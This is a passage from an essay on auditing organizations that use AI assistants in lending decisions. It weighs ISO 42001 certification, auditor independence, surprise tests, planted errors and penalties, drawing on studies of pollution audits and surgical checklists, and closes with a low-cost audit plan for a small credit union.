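*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certifiers, reproduces many of the requirements of both standards. It divides the initial audit into two stages. In the first, the auditors study documents to understand the design of the management system. In the second, they evaluate whether the organization has implemented the system effectively and follows its own policies and procedures. Their methods must include interviews, observation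 and a review of records.

A certification audit should involve more than reading policies. If the auditors asked for the lender's second readings from October, they would find 5 out of 50, which clearly departs from the lender's own procedure. The auditors must also determine whether the management system has achieved its objectives. The certifier can't sell the client advice on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits. The auditors can't make the final decision on the certificate.

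The audit could still miss most of the lender's problems. If the lender formally cut its second readings to five a month, its work in October would match its procedure, and the auditors would find the problem only if they noticed that five are too few to achieve the objective. They must use "appropriate sampling", but the general rule sets no minimum number of records. They may repeat a review or plant errors but don't have to. They might interview a few underwriters, watch them for a morning, find 60 complete records, and certify the lender even though its staff miss nearly half of the planted errors.

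The lender could also leave car loans out of the certificate's scope, although the certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a vendor's guide, says organizations commonly exclude AI systems that are hard to audit, but a vendor's impression is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The lender could also benefit from knowing when auditors will come. The certifier agrees on the dates with the client in advance, and each auditor normally has a guide, who can be one of the client's staff. After certification, surveillance audits take place at least once a calendar year, except in years when the certificate is up for renewal, and they needn't cover the whole system. The certifier can come at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended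 certificate, but not routinely. A lender could therefore restart its second readings a month before each visit. An auditor who looked only at recent files might miss the earlier gap, which monthly counts for the whole year would show.

### Audits reward what auditors can see

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a broader objection in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that auditors often examine an organization's system for controlling the work rather than the work itself, so the organization has to produce records that they can check. Staff then put effort into the records, and managers may come to define good work as whatever an auditor can verify. Power thought this could go wrong either because the organization keeps the audit separate from its real work, much as Meyer and Rowan described, or because the audit's demands come to determine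 how the work is done.

An underwriter at the lender who has ten minutes per file and spends two of them on the review record has eight left to check the payslips. If the auditor criticizes short explanations, the lender may add more boxes to the form. That could leave the underwriter only six minutes for the payslips, making the reviews worse even though the records look better.

Planted errors partly answer Power's objection, because they test attention directly. But the share caught can become a target. If managers' bonuses depend on underwriters catching 80% of the planted errors, managers may train them to look for the kinds of error in last year's test. Underwriters may also learn to recognize the planted applications, for example because the applicants' names look invented or the payslips are a year old. They would then score well without reading real applications any more carefully.

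### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whom the lender chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it, because the lender could hire a more lenient certifier next time. The ban on consulting removes a different conflict of interest, so this one remains.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her co-authors randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund, and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

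The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure than how attentive an underwriter is. Still, lenders could copy the arrangement by paying into a shared fund and letting a regulator or trade association assign the auditors. Even without a fund, the furniture chain that offers the lender's loans could insist on choosing the auditor.

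### Rotation, surprise and penalties

Varying the tests makes it harder to prepare for them. The PCAOB tells auditors to change the type, timing and amount of testing from year to year so that companies can't predict it. For AI, an auditor could check inventory coverage and planted errors every year, and pick two of the other seven markers at random without telling the lender which. Each of the seven would have a 36% chance of going unchecked for three years in a row ((5/7)³), but the lender couldn't know which one it could safely neglect.

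Rotation makes it harder to tell whether a practice has faded, because an auditor needs to repeat the same measurement to see a change. That is a reason to keep the two fixed markers. She can still vary the errors she plants, as long as some are of the same kind and difficulty each year.

A surprise test also needs consequences, or the lender can ignore the result. The most direct evidence for combining surprise tests with consequences comes from a Chinese hospital. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues, 2021) covers 860 operations at five hospitals, where observers recorded whether teams carried out each of the 22 items on the World Health Organization's list. Staff had signed off every checklist as complete, but the teams had carried out only 79.8% of the items on average.

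At the hospital the study calls site D, the figure was 95.7%, compared with 78.7% at the next-best hospital. Inspectors at site D could check an operating team at any time. Staff who didn't take the checklist seriously risked losing about $15 from their salary and having to discuss it at their annual appraisal. Teams there carried out 21 of the 22 items in every operation, but did the other one, introducing themselves by name and role, in only 6%. China's official checklist leaves that item out, so the inspectors may not have enforced it.

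This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that inspections and fines work. Site D was one of five hospitals, and nobody had measured its compliance before the inspections began. The hospital had set up the inspection group voluntarily to improve its national ranking, so its managers may have cared more about safety procedures in general. Each hospital chose one operating room for the study, and a local staff member was the observer. Anesthesiologists also led the main pre-operative check in most of site D's operations, and surgeons answered more of their questions at hospitals where anesthesiologists led it. But that can't explain the whole difference, because two other hospitals with the same arrangement reached only 66% and 74%.

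The study also didn't test whether patients at site D did better. Missing instruments delayed 48 of the 200 operations observed there, far more than at any other site. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist helped teams find problems before surgery. The delays also mean that instruments were poorly prepared at a site with near-perfect checklist compliance.

Fining the lender's underwriters individually would probably do more harm than good. Anyone can read out a checklist when told to, but noticing a missing debt takes time and attention that an underwriter may not have. An underwriter who expects to lose pay for missing an error also has a reason to challenge every file or find out when the next test is. Penalizing the lender would be fairer. For example, a customer could make its contract depend on the results, or the lender could agree to process fewer applications with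 the assistant until its underwriters reach the pass mark.

Certifiers already have some power of this kind. They must suspend a certificate if an organization persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, and can withdraw it if the organization doesn't fix the problem. But they can also reduce the certificate's scope to exclude the part that failed. If the lender were certified for both personal and car loans, it might lose certification for personal loans and continue to advertise its certification for car loans.

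### An audit for a small deployer

A small organization can't afford all of this and doesn't need it. Suppose a credit union with six employees uses one AI assistant to help decide 30 loan applications a month. It could ask a loan officer from another credit union to do the audit, and later do the same for that credit union.

| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Look for AI subscriptions in a year's bank and card statements, and ask each employee which tools they use | 3 hours |
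| Follow one refused application from start to finish | 2 hours |
| Check 22 review records chosen at random | 4 hours |
| Plant ten errors over two months | 4 hours |
| Make one unannounced visit | 2 hours |

This 15-hour check would be less precise than the bigger audit. If all 22 records are complete, the visitor can be 90% confident that fewer than 10% are missing. If staff catch five of the ten planted errors, their true catch rate could be between about 24% and 76%. But staff who catch 80% of errors on average would catch five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time, so even this small test can reveal a serious problem. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

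Small organizations also keep fewer formal records. The PCAOB lets auditors of smaller companies combine interviews with observing activities, reading less formal documents and repeating some of the work. At the credit union, a manager's handwritten notes on an application might be better evidence of a careful review than a completed form. With so few staff, the same person may have to operate the assistant and check its work. The visitor should look for a substitute for an independent check, such as a board member who rereads five refusals a month.

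Surprise tests are harder to arrange where everyone knows every customer. A loan officer who sees 30 applications a month would probably notice a planted one from a stranger with no phone number. The auditor could instead openly ask her to review ten old applications, some with errors in their summaries. Knowing it was a test, she would probably read more carefully than usual. A good score would therefore prove little, but a bad one would show that she misses errors even when she is looking for them.
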